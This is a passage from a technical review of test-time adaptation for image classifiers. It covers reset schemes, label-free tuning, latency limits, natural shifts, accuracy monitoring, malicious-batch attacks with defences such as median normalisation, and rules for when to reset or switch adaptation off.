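On the hardest level, accuracy was lower when predictions were more concentrated (a correlation of −0.88). This result comes from EATA without its anchor, which collapses badly there, so it is weaker evidence about whether $C_t$ can signal a collapse before it happens. Precise detection may not matter much, since in one experiment a more sensitive trigger improved accuracy despite causing more unnecessary resets.

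ASR also tries to restore useful knowledge after a reset. It keeps a long-term average $\bar\theta$ of the adapted weights and their importances $\bar F_i$, and adds the penalty

$$\lambda_F\sum_i\bar F_i\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2.$$

This looks like EATA's anchor, but it pulls the model towards weights learned from target data instead of towards the source. The table shows the results on CCC.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
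|---|---|---|---|
| EATA without its anchor, full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| EATA without its anchor, ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID, full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID, ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

ASR gains about two points over regular full resets at the easy level, two to three at medium and seven at hard. Adding ASR to ROID increases the time per batch from 0.125 to 0.20 seconds.

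### Is anything carried from one shift to the next?

An ablation on three of the CCC runs suggests that the early layers are worth keeping during a reset. When Lim and colleagues made every reset a full one and left the rest of ASR unchanged, average accuracy fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. Removing the pull towards remembered weights lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points. But CCC changes gradually, so the images just after a reset closely resemble those just before it, and the early layers may only be helping the model continue with the same shift.

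Repeating the same shifts is a more direct test. Lim and colleagues cycled through four ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times, and did the same with four picture styles: clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches.

| Method | Corruptions, first visit | Corruptions, 20th visit | Styles, first visit | Styles, 20th visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 35.3 | 38.0 | 46.0 | 46.2 |
| ROID, full reset every 1,000 steps | 35.6 | 35.8 | 46.1 | 45.6 |
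| ROID, ASR | 35.7 | 43.0 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| ROID, ASR without remembered weights | 35.4 | 41.2 | – | – |

On corruptions, ASR improved by 7.3 points between the first visit and the last. Most of that improvement remained without the remembered weights, so it came mainly from changes that the partial resets did not erase. The figure for full resets is low partly because a reset falls during the 20th visit. In a similar test with an irregular schedule, EATA without its anchor but with full resets scored 30.6%, 35.7% and 36.2% on its first three visits, then 30.9% after a reset, which erased about five points of useful adjustment.

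The model had therefore learned something that helped when the corruptions returned, but it may not have learned about the corruptions in general. Each visit used 5,000 images per corruption, so 20 visits would need 100,000, but ImageNet-C has only 50,000 for each corruption at one severity. The model must have trained on many images more than once. Three of the four corruptions are also kinds of noise, so a change that helps with one would probably help with the others. With the four picture styles, which differ more from one another, 20 visits improved ASR's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

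## Performance under realistic conditions

Most of the gains described so far come from image classification experiments that let researchers tune a method on labelled test images and run it without a time limit. A deployed system has no labels to tune on, and a late answer may be useless. Its images also rarely differ from the training images by a single synthetic corruption.

### Choosing settings without labels

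Every method that trains at test time has settings, such as its learning rate. In ordinary training, developers choose settings by accuracy on held-out labelled images, but they have none for an unknown target. According to *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025), results on TTAB, a benchmark of ten methods from *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), depended heavily on these settings and on the source model. But TTAB compared the methods at settings chosen with the test labels, so the comparison shows only what each method could achieve with perfect tuning.

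Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tried selection rules that a developer could actually use. They ran each method with eight combinations of learning rate and momentum, plus eight further configurations for EATA and SAR, and let each rule pick one:

- *Source accuracy* tests the adapted model on held-out source images.
- *Other dataset* reuses the settings that worked best on a different labelled benchmark.
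- *Entropy* prefers confident predictions on the target images.
- *Consistency* prefers predictions that change little when an image is altered.
- *100 labels* measures accuracy on 100 randomly chosen target images.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C with batches of ten. The frozen baseline is 18.0%. AdaContrast trains the whole network with pseudo-labels and contrastive learning.

| Method | Entropy | Consistency | Source accuracy | Other dataset | 100 labels | All test labels |
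|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 2.0 | 23.4 | 28.9 | 14.6 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| AdaContrast | 33.3 | 3.9 | 33.3 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 33.3 |
| Tent | 1.5 | 29.8 | 28.0 | 31.1 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| SAR | 8.4 | 31.2 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 31.3 |
| MEMO | 22.6 | 24.4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 23.6 | 25.0 |

EATA ranks first when its settings are tuned on the test labels and last, below the frozen baseline, when they are tuned on another dataset. Part of its lead when tuned on the test labels may come from having twice as many configurations to choose from. MEMO's performance hardly depends on how its settings are chosen because it resets after every image, so the harm from a bad setting can't build up across images.

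Choosing settings by lowest entropy works very badly for methods that minimise entropy, because a collapsed model gets the best possible score. Consistency works better for these methods but fails badly for AdaContrast, which already trains for consistency. Cygert and colleagues therefore suggest choosing settings by a measure that the method doesn't optimise. In the standard tests, this usually gave accuracy within a few points of the best settings, but it did not when they made the test stream longer. When they repeated the CIFAR-100-C test data ten times, Tent reached 28.7% accuracy with settings chosen on another dataset, compared with 60.4% with the best settings.

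The only rules for choosing settings that worked reliably used some labels or source data. Accuracy on source data clearly separated collapsed models from working ones, though it seldom identified the best setting. With 100 target labels, most methods came within one point of perfect tuning. An accuracy of 30% measured on 100 images has a standard error of about 4.6 points, but the worst settings differ from good ones by far more than this, so 100 images are plenty to tell an accuracy of 2% from one of 30%.

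### Time limits

In standard tests, each batch waits until the model has finished adapting to the previous one. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) measured what happens when data or users don't wait. They timed nine methods on a ResNet-50 with batches of 64 ImageNet-C images, then scored them under three kinds of limit.

Under *hard deadlines*, batches arrive at a fixed rate and the system loses those it has no time to process. If it answers a fraction $\alpha$ of the batches with average accuracy $\bar a_{\text{served}}$, its score is

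$$U_{\text{deadline}}=\alpha\,\bar a_{\text{served}}.$$

The frozen model takes about 39 milliseconds per batch, and Tent takes 97. With a new batch arriving every 39.9 milliseconds, Tent processed 41.2% of batches at 40.3% accuracy, for a score of 16.6%. The frozen model processed every batch and scored 18.2%. To match it, Tent would have needed $18.2/0.412=44.2\%$ accuracy on the batches it processed.

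Under *fading value*, the system answers every batch, but an answer delayed by $d$ is worth only a fraction of its accuracy:

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{1+d/(T-\lambda)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the normal response time of 39.9 milliseconds, and $T$ is the response time at which an answer loses half its value. Tent delays each answer by 57.3 milliseconds on average. If $T$ is 50 milliseconds, $\kappa=1/(1+57.3/10.1)=0.15$, which reduces an accuracy of 42.9% to a score of 6.5%.

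A *budget* fixes the total time the system may spend on adaptation, after which it must stop changing the model. The table shows the strictest version of each limit. AdaBN here recomputes the normalisation statistics for each batch, ETA is EATA without its anchor, and SHOT-IM uses only SHOT's information maximisation loss. NEO adjusts features without gradients. CMF is gradient-based and had the highest accuracy on 10 of the 15 corruptions when time was unlimited.

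| Method | Time per batch (ms) | No limit | Hard deadlines | Fading value | One-second budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 39 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| NEO | 39 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| AdaBN | 41 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 31.7 |
| Tent | 97 | 42.9 | 16.6 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| ETA | 98 | 48.4 | 18.7 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| SHOT-IM | 121 | 42.4 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 32.2 |
| CMF | 160 | 49.1 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
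| SAR | 195 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

AdaBN keeps nearly all its gain because it adds only about two milliseconds. Most gradient methods fall below the frozen baseline under every limit, though they do much better when the limits are looser. When batches arrived every 160 milliseconds, the ranking of methods was almost the same as with no limit (a correlation of 0.97, compared with −0.19 under the strictest deadlines). Over 16 limits and 15 corruptions, ETA won 103 of the 240 comparisons and CMF won only 29, because CMF's small accuracy advantage rarely made up for its extra time.

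The scores under hard deadlines count every missed batch as wrong. A system that could fall back on the frozen model would lose less, although running two models at once may be too demanding for a small device. The delay is also partly avoidable. Tent finishes its prediction after 41 milliseconds and spends another 56 on the gradient step, which only helps later batches. A system could skip that step whenever it fell behind, but none of the tested methods do.

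Most gradient methods dropped to 0.1% accuracy, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, once they had used up their budget and stopped adapting. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to the stored normalisation statistics, which these methods had estimated from too few batches. SHOT-IM started from the source model's statistics instead. It used up its budget on about 13 batches and then classified the rest with 32.2% accuracy without further changes, so its learned adjustment had a recovered share of about 24%. The model may have learned little besides the new statistics, though, because recomputing them for every batch gives almost the same accuracy.

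Limited time also changed the rankings in tests with other networks, other datasets and a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. The exact scores apply only to the hardware that produced them.

### Few images and small devices

A phone or a wildlife camera may collect images slowly and have enough power to adapt only occasionally. Danilowski and colleagues therefore let each method adapt a model to a small set of images, froze the adapted model and tested it on all 10,000 images with the same corruption. They also stopped the model from recomputing its statistics during the test, so most of any gain must come from what the model stored.

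On CIFAR-10-C with severe Gaussian noise, a frozen 26-layer ResNet scored 26.9%. Tent and SAR brought no improvement when they adapted to 512 images or fewer. SHOT reached 37.1% on the full test set after adapting to 128 images, and about 74% after adapting to 8,192. The smaller gain is fairly clean evidence of learned adjustment, because the model had adapted to only 1.3% of the test images, compared with 82% for the larger gain. With so few adaptation images, the score also depends a lot on which images are tested. SHOT scored 45.3% on the 128 images it had adapted to, eight points more than on the full set.

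SHOT could also adapt without images from every class. After adapting to images from only two of the ten classes, the ResNet scored 57.4% on the full test set, and its accuracy on the eight missing classes more than doubled. It must have learned something about the noise that applied to all classes. However, the frozen model labelled too many noisy images as frogs, so results on small groups of classes depended on whether they included frogs.

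Adaptation was much harder when the adaptation set contained several corruptions. No method clearly improved on the frozen model, and SHOT did worse than it on the full test set. Danilowski and colleagues suggest that SHOT's clustering step gives wrong pseudo-labels when images with different corruptions mix in feature space. They also conclude that every method fails when corruptions overlap within one image, citing a fall in SHOT's accuracy from 79.9% with one corruption to 39.1% with three. That conclusion is too strong without a comparison with the frozen model, because three overlapping corruptions destroy more of the image than one does.

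On a Raspberry Pi, SHOT's peak memory was only 8% higher than the unadapted model's, even though SHOT uses gradients. Gradient methods have to store each layer's output until they compute the gradient, so their memory use grows with the batch size. T3A, which adjusts the final classifier without gradients, used 5% more memory than the unadapted model but did not improve accuracy on this corruption. Avoiding gradients could save more memory with larger images and networks than those in this test.

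### Natural shifts

WILDS, the collection of real-world shifts described earlier, originally contained only labelled data. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of its ten datasets. They then trained models on both the labelled source data and the unlabelled data before deployment, which gives a method far more data and time than test-time adaptation would.

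The table shows their results for the three image classification datasets, using the same measures as before. The last column shows how much the extra images helped when the researchers also supplied their labels.

| Dataset | Where the unlabelled images come from | Plain training | Best method with unlabelled images | With their labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Other cameras | 32.2 | 32.1 | 44.0 |
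| FMoW | Target years and regions | 34.8 | 37.8 | 58.7 |
| Camelyon17 | Target hospital | 82.0 | 91.4 | – |

On FMoW, the best method achieved only 13% of the gain that came from labelling the extra images, so the images contained useful information that the methods mostly could not extract without labels. The methods produced a large gain only on Camelyon17. Augmentation had already raised the accuracy of plain training there from 70.8% to 82.0%, so it accounts for more of the total improvement than the unlabelled images do. The method most similar to test-time self-training, which recomputes its pseudo-labels for every batch, lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 67.7%, though both figures varied by seven or eight points between runs.

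More recent work shows that test-time methods can do better than these results. The bias-corrected entropy minimisation of Nielen and colleagues, described earlier, reached 96.5% on Camelyon17. But that correction suits Camelyon17's balanced classes, and many natural datasets are imbalanced.

Office-Home, a harder test, has images of 65 kinds of everyday objects in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) trained models on one style and adapted them to another, covering all 12 ordered pairs of styles. They reset the model after each batch and selected among ten configurations, using either labels or one of 12 label-free rules. In one version of the test, the options for the label-free rules also included not adapting.

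| Method | Frozen baseline | Best label-free rule | Chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOT | 57.0 | 35.6 | 59.1 |
| SHOT, or no adaptation | 57.0 | 35.6 | 60.2 |
| Tent | 57.0 | 44.9 | 49.3 |
| Tent, or no adaptation | 57.0 | 55.9 | 57.2 |

With perfect tuning, SHOT gained only two to three points. Tent gained only 0.2 points, even when labels were used to reject it for any shift where it did harm. With settings chosen by any of the label-free rules, both methods scored below the frozen model, even when the frozen model was one of the options. On CIFAR-10-C, by contrast, Tent beat the frozen model with the settings chosen by each of the 12 rules. Ericsson and colleagues conclude that success on synthetic benchmarks may not carry over to real adaptation problems.

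Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023) found larger gains on Office-Home in a second benchmark, *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They let online methods keep their changes from batch to batch, and chose settings using labels from only one of the 12 shifts. The frozen baseline scored 59.8%. Recomputing the statistics lowered this to 59.3%, while EATA reached 60.7% and T3A 63.8%. NRC, a source-free method that makes many passes over all the target images, reached 69.6%. The small gain in the first study was therefore partly due to its choice of methods and to resetting them after every batch.

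T3A's success doesn't extend to corruptions, and on CIFAR-100-C it reduced accuracy from 53.6% to 37.7%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a change of style alters the normalisation statistics only slightly. This would explain why methods that correct these statistics help less on Office-Home and why adjusting the classifier helps more. The best methods for CLIP also differ between corruptions and natural shifts.

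Results on natural shifts also vary between studies of the same dataset. Yu and colleagues found that EATA raised accuracy from 56.7% to 60.9% on a 126-class version of DomainNet, using batches of 64. Cygert and colleagues used batches of ten and found that five of six tunable methods, including EATA, did worse than the frozen model even with perfect tuning. Smaller batches give noisier statistics and gradients, which may explain part of the difference.

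### Video recognition

Consecutive video clips often show the same action, and this makes it harder to adapt from their statistics. Sacilotti, dos Santos and Almeida (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts*, avoid such statistics. Their method, TADD, averages CLIP's features over 16 frames and passes them through a small *adapter*, a two-layer network trained on labelled source videos. At test time, it trains a copy of the adapter so that its predictions $q$ stay close to those of frozen CLIP and of the original adapter:

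$$L=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p_{\text{CLIP}})+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p_{\text{source}}),\qquad \lambda=0.1.$$

On two collections of videos that share 12 actions, the source adapter scored 79.8% without adaptation, frozen CLIP scored 85.2% and TADD scored 87.4%. TADD's gain is 7.6 points over the unadapted source adapter and 2.2 over frozen CLIP. Tent scored 78.2%, below both of these frozen models.

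It isn't clear how much of this gain is adaptation. For a single video, the prediction that minimises the loss is

$$q_c\propto\big(p_{\text{CLIP},c}\;p_{\text{source},c}^{\,\lambda}\big)^{1/(1+\lambda)},$$

which is just a weighted average, on a logarithmic scale, of two fixed models' predictions. A system could compute this without training anything at test time, and any improvement from it would be tolerance. TADD may do better because it trains one adapter on many videos, but the published comparisons don't include this simple control.

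TADD beat frozen CLIP on the other two benchmarks, by 1.4 points for sports videos and 6.5 for everyday actions, averaged over all pairs of datasets. The gain for everyday actions is uncertain, however, because the main results and an ablation give different accuracies for frozen CLIP. On the three shifts that appear in both, TADD's average gain is 7.0 points over the lower baseline but only 1.8 over the higher one.

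### Driving

A driving system has to detect its surroundings and plan a path, and more confident detection doesn't guarantee better planning. The method by Fang and colleagues therefore adds a second signal to entropy. A moment after the system predicts the car's position, it can observe where the car actually is. The method re-runs the earlier prediction with the current parameters $\theta$ and measures the squared error:

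$$L_{\text{plan}}(\theta)=\lVert \hat p_t(\theta)-p_t^{\text{observed}}\rVert^2.$$

The method takes a gradient step on the sum of entropy and a multiple of the planning error, changing only normalisation parameters. It then limits how far these parameters can move from their running average, and keeps the update only if the planning error has fallen. Adaptation takes 19.9 milliseconds on average and changes 0.11% of the model's parameters.

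On recorded drives with severe corruptions, the method reversed on average 30.0% of the increase in collisions and recovered the 36.4% of lost trajectory accuracy mentioned earlier. Its updates carried over between samples within each scene, so some of this recovery may be learned adjustment. The much lower recovery in the composite driving score was measured in a separate test that reset the model after every sample, so all of that recovery is compensation.

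The observed position is a better signal than entropy because it is measured independently of the model's predictions. But the model didn't control the car in the recorded drives, so the observed positions show the original driver's path, which is also the reference for the trajectory error. If the model were driving, a car that accurately followed a bad plan would end up close to its predicted position, and the planning error would reveal little about the quality of the plan. Only a test with the model in control could show whether the gains persist.

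### Detection and regression

Some adaptation methods are hard to apply to tasks other than classification. The WILDS experiments with unlabelled data include finding wheat heads in photographs of fields and estimating wealth from satellite images. Cropping a photograph can remove a wheat head, so the original label no longer fits. Pseudo-labels for classes have no direct equivalent when the answer is a number. On wheat, the best method with unlabelled images scored 49.3%, compared with 50.5% for standard training without them. On wealth, the correlation for the worst group fell from 0.49 to 0.45. These methods train the model before deployment, so the results are only indirect evidence about test-time adaptation.

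| Condition | Effect on the reported gain | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen without labels | Ranges from almost no loss to collapse; 100 target labels usually prevent most of the loss | Strong on corruptions, with two independent studies |
| Strict time limits | Most gradient methods fall below the frozen baseline; recomputed statistics keep most of their gain | Strong for the tested hardware, but sensitive to how missed answers count |
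| Few target images | Tent and SAR gain nothing from up to 512 images; SHOT gains from 128 | Moderate, from small networks and datasets |
| Several corruptions in the adaptation set | No clear gain, and harm from SHOT | Moderate, from one study |
| Natural shifts | Small or negative for many methods, with larger gains on tissue slides | Moderate, because studies of the same dataset disagree |
| Video recognition | 1.4 to 6.5 points over frozen CLIP | Weak, with inconsistent baselines and a missing control |
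| Driving | Recovers 36.4% of lost trajectory accuracy but 9.3% of the lost driving score | Weak, because the model never controlled the car |
| Detection and regression | No gain from unlabelled images | Weak for test-time adaptation, since the models trained in advance |

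## Monitoring adaptation without labels

A hundred labelled target images are usually enough to reject settings that make a model collapse, but they measure accuracy only when the test is run. An adapting model changes with every batch, and the images may change too. Without new labels, an operator has to infer accuracy from the model's own outputs, which adaptation also changes.

### Confidence stops being a gauge

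The obvious substitute for accuracy, average confidence (the mean probability that the model gives to its predicted class), is unreliable even before adaptation. When Press and colleagues used it to estimate a ResNet-50's accuracy on 23 ImageNet-scale datasets, the estimates were off by 26.0 percentage points on average. The error was 99.9 points on one collection of deliberately obscured images, so the model must have been almost completely confident and almost always wrong.

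Entropy minimisation makes the problem worse because it raises confidence whether or not the predictions improve. In the raven and gull example, reducing entropy raised accuracy under lighter haze and lowered it under thicker haze, but confidence rose in both cases. Overconfidence also undermines any rule based on a fixed confidence level. If a clinic sends every prediction below 80% confidence to a doctor, the doctor will see fewer of an overconfident model's mistakes.

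### Weighted Flips

Press and colleagues propose counting how many predictions change during adaptation. Entropy minimisation works at first by tightening clusters of images, so few predictions should change if the source model already clusters the images well, and many if it doesn't.

Their method, *Weighted Flips*, records the source model's predictions for 1,000 target images, adapts the model with RDumb for 1,000 batches and then classifies the same images again. It adds up the changed predictions, or flips:

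$$\mathrm{WF}=\sum_i \mathbf 1[\text{prediction } i \text{ changed}]\;c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the percentile of image $i$'s initial confidence, written as a fraction. A flip counts for more if the model started out confident. Here is an example with four images:

| Image | Initial confidence | Percentile $c_i$ | Before | After | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1.00 | Gull | Gull | 0 |
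| B | 80% | 0.75 | Raven | Gull | 0.75 |
| C | 60% | 0.50 | Raven | Raven | 0 |
| D | 40% | 0.25 | Gull | Raven | 0.25 |

The total is 1.0, which corresponds to 250 for 1,000 images. A curve fitted to labelled ImageNet images and a few held-out corruptions converts this into an accuracy:

$$f(250)=0.00036\times250^2-0.32\times250+75.66=18.2\%.$$

If only image D had changed, the estimate would be 57.1%. (Four images are far too few for a real estimate, but the method worked about as well with 100 as with 1,000.)

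The table compares Weighted Flips with four other estimators. It gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Estimator | What it uses | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | Average of 23 datasets | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | Average confidence | 10.1 | 45.1 | 26.0 | 99.9 |
| DoC | Average confidence, corrected by its error on source images | 6.6 | 41.6 | 22.3 | 96.3 |
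| ATC | Share of images above a learned confidence threshold | 7.4 | 20.5 | 11.8 | 99.9 |
| COT | Distance between the model's outputs on source and target images | 2.2 | 30.4 | 8.2 | 30.4 |
| Weighted Flips | Changed predictions | 4.8 | 21.6 | 5.75 | 21.6 |

COT was more accurate on ImageNet-C, but Weighted Flips failed less badly on other datasets. Weighted Flips had its largest errors on ImageNet-A and on NINCO (18.1 points), which contains objects outside ImageNet's classes. It also worked poorly on CIFAR-10, where at most five predictions changed per corrupted dataset and the error was 16.6 points even with a refitted curve.

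Weighted Flips is slow for a monitor because it uses 1,000 batches of 64 images, or 64,000 images in total. On a subset of ten datasets, stopping after 500 batches reduced the average error from 4.1 to 3.0 points, but stopping after 50 raised it to 10.1.

A more basic limitation is that the method estimates the source model's accuracy on the new images. This estimate indicates how severe the shift is but not whether adaptation has helped, because when adaptation flips a prediction, it may correct a mistake or introduce one. The estimate's average error of 5.75 points is also larger than many of the gains from adaptation.

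### An alarm with a limit on false alarms

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower question of whether the adapting model's error has risen too far above the source model's error on ordinary images. Its monitor calculates a lower bound on the average error since deployment and raises an alarm when that bound is too high.

The monitor flags an image as a likely mistake if the model's uncertainty, one minus its highest class probability, exceeds a threshold. The true error rate is then

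$$P(\text{wrong})=P(\text{flagged})-P(\text{flagged, right})+P(\text{unflagged, wrong}).$$

Only the first term is observable without labels. The monitor replaces the other two with $r_0$, the share of labelled source images that it flags even though the source model got them right. After $t$ batches, the bound is

$$\text{average error}\;\ge\;\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}P_k(\text{flagged})-r_0.$$

The bound is valid if the average share of target images that are flagged but classified correctly is at most $r_0$ plus the average share that are unflagged but misclassified. Suppose the monitor flags 50% of target images and $r_0$ is 8%. The lower bound on the error is then 50% − 8% = 42%. If 12% of the images are flagged but classified correctly and 6% are unflagged but misclassified, the assumption holds, because 12% is less than 8% + 6% = 14%. The true error is (50% − 12%) + 6% = 44%.

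The monitor also allows for sampling error. It subtracts a margin from the target bound to get $L_t$, adds one to the source error to get $U$, and raises an alarm when

$$L_t>U+\epsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase in error that the operator will accept, usually five points in the experiments. With ordinary confidence intervals, checking after every batch would make a false alarm increasingly likely. Schirmer and colleagues therefore use a *confidence sequence*, whose bounds hold at all times at once with a chosen probability. They set the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 20%. This guarantee also requires independent test data, which consecutive video frames would not provide.

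A fixed uncertainty threshold would fail because Tent makes predictions more confident over time. So after every update, the monitor runs the adapted model on the labelled source images and chooses a new threshold that best separates right from wrong predictions. The main experiments used 1,000 source images and ImageNet batches of 32, so the monitor processed about 31 source images for every target image. Using only 100 source images delayed detection only slightly, if at all.

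On ImageNet images with severe Gaussian noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 batches (800 images) for all four main adaptation methods. It raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet photographs or on satellite images where the error rose but remained acceptable. A simpler monitor that treated uncertainty as if it were the error rate raised a false alarm on ordinary photographs when the model was adapted with CoTTA, and it missed every violation on yearbook portraits.

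The monitor also detected a deliberately induced collapse, in which Tent used a very high learning rate and soon assigned every image to one class. This is surprising because the monitor relies on the model's own uncertainty. It probably worked because a collapsed model also misclassifies most of the labelled source images, which moves the threshold. A model that failed only on target images while becoming more confident would be harder to detect.

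The uncertainty-based alarm failed under a severe shift for T3A and another method that adapts only the last layer. Measuring each image's distance from the nearest class prototype worked better. The assumption behind the bound held in nearly all the tests, but checking it requires target labels, so an operator can't confirm it in a new deployment.

Averaging error over the whole stream can also delay an alarm. Suppose a model's error is 20% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 60%, and the alarm goes off when the average exceeds 25%. Even if the errors were known exactly, the average would take another 143 batches to cross that level.

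An alarm doesn't show that adaptation is doing harm, because the monitor compares the adapted model on target images with the source model on *source* images. Under severe noise, the adapted model can do much worse than the source model did on source images and still do much better than the unadapted model would on the same noisy images.

### Malicious inputs

A frozen classifier predicts each image independently. With test-time adaptation, every input can alter the batch statistics or weights that the model uses for other images, so someone who controls some of the inputs can cause errors on images they don't control.

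In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) first measured the danger of malicious images in a test batch. When 5% of the images in a batch were malicious, they could make the model assign a chosen wrong label to another ImageNet-C image more than 92% of the time. This was close to a worst case, since the attacker knew the model's weights and could see the other images in the batch.

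In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) removed both advantages and measured the error on other users' images. The table shows the error under the most harmful attack, out of seven tried on CIFAR-10-C and five on ImageNet-C, when malicious inputs arrived throughout the stream.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attacked | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, attacked |
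|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 43.8 | 43.8 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Tent | 19.7 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 78.0 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 45.2 | – | – |
| SAR | 18.9 | 26.8 | 61.3 | 72.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 18.3 | 63.0 | 68.8 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 19.1 | 53.4 | 59.9 |

Su and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overstated the risk from attacks. That is fair for CoTTA and ROID, but Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C nearly quadrupled. On ImageNet-C, the attacked methods still had lower error than the frozen baseline.

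### Defences and what they cost

One defence, *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), makes the batch statistics harder to distort by replacing the mean in each normalisation layer with the median. If five brightness values are 3, 4, 4, 5 and 104, the mean is 24 but the median is 4. Malicious values can't push the median outside the range of the benign ones unless they make up at least half the batch. The table shows the effect on a model that only recomputes its statistics, with 20% malicious images in each CIFAR batch and 10% in each ImageNet-C batch.

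| Dataset | Forced wrong label, mean | Forced wrong label, median | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 83.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 91.8% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 97.8% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

The 2.9 points lost on ImageNet-C are about a fifth of the gain from recomputing the statistics there. The raven and gull example illustrates one possible reason for the loss. If a hazy batch is 55% ravens, the mean brightness is 3.8, but the median is 3.3, much closer to the ravens' brightness. Using the median instead of the mean as the threshold lowers accuracy from 97.4% to 94.7%.

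Input filtering is less dependable. Filters such as EATA's remove uncertain predictions, but Park and colleagues found that malicious images tended to produce confident ones. In their tests, malicious images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% of what remained afterwards. Su and colleagues found that an entropy filter reduced the error of plain entropy minimisation from 73.9% to 35.9% when malicious images caused uncertainty, but only from 54.1% to 46.2% when they caused confident mistakes. Adding altered copies of each image reduced the error in the confident case to 24.0%, and averaging the weights over time reduced it to 20.2%.

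Limiting updates slows both the damage and useful adaptation. A running average of the statistics that keeps 80% of its previous value cut wrong labels forced by an attack on ImageNet-C from 97.8% to 11.0%, but it takes longer to follow a real shift. CoTTA and ROID, which limit how fast their weights can move, had lower error than Tent on CIFAR-10-C even without an attack, so this protection doesn't have to reduce accuracy. However, CoTTA collapsed on the much longer CCC streams, so resistance to malicious inputs doesn't guarantee stability.

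*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) instead proposes a protective layer that developers can wrap around existing methods.

Adapting to each image separately and then resetting removes this route of attack, but the gain is smaller. In tests by Cygert and colleagues, MEMO gained only about half as much as Tent on ImageNet-C, even with perfect tuning.

### Continuing, resetting or switching off

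None of the label-free signals directly compares the adapted model with the frozen one. With a few target labels, the operator can make this comparison by running both models on the same labeled images. Only images on which the models disagree help the operator choose between them.

Suppose an operator labels 100 randomly chosen target images. The adapted model alone is right on 18, the frozen model alone is right on 6, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest. The adapted model leads by 12 points, with a standard error of about 4.7. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, give a limit on what further labels could add. For two models, the expected gain in accuracy is at most

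$$\frac{\sqrt{d^2+s^2}-d}{2},$$

where $d$ is the estimated lead and $s$ its standard deviation. Here the limit is about half a point, so more labels are probably not worth buying. The labelled images must represent the rest of the batch, because with a biased selection, more labels can make the operator surer of the wrong choice.

PORTAL uses such comparisons to choose a model for each batch. On PACS images sorted by class, an adapted model that recomputed its statistics and averaged its predictions over mirrored copies scored 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged model and 51.3% for PORTAL. PORTAL barely improved on the unchanged model, but it avoided the 28-point loss caused by adaptation. On CIFAR-10-C, where adaptation nearly always helps, PORTAL scored 79.3% and constant adaptation scored 79.7%. PORTAL used about 612 labels for the 15 corruptions, while a similar rule that kept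 requesting labels used 7,065.

Resetting the model requires less evidence than switching adaptation off, because the model can adapt again afterwards. However, a reset can lower accuracy until the model has readapted. The following rule assumes that the operator keeps a frozen copy of the model and some labelled source images.

| Choice | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Continue | The adapted model beats the frozen one on recent, representative target labels by more than sampling error. A silent alarm is not enough. |
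| Reset | The adapted model has deteriorated: its accuracy on source images drops sharply, its predictions concentrate on a few classes, or it falls behind the frozen model on target labels. |
| Switch adaptation off | After a reset and renewed adaptation, the model again loses to the frozen one on target labels. Untrusted users sharing batches or weights with others are also sufficient reason if no tested defence is in place. |
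| Take the system out of use | Both models fall below the required accuracy on target labels. |

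## How to tell learned adjustment from tolerance

Testing on a hundred labeled target images may show that an adapted model beats the frozen one, but not whether the extra accuracy comes from tolerance, compensation or learned adjustment. An experiment can separate these explanations because they predict different results on images the model has not adapted to.

### The test

The experiment needs two shifts, A and B, such as Gaussian noise and fog, and labels for scoring.

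1. Split the photographs at random into two halves with the same class frequencies.
2. Let the method adapt to the first half under shift A. Store everything it has changed, including its normalisation statistics.
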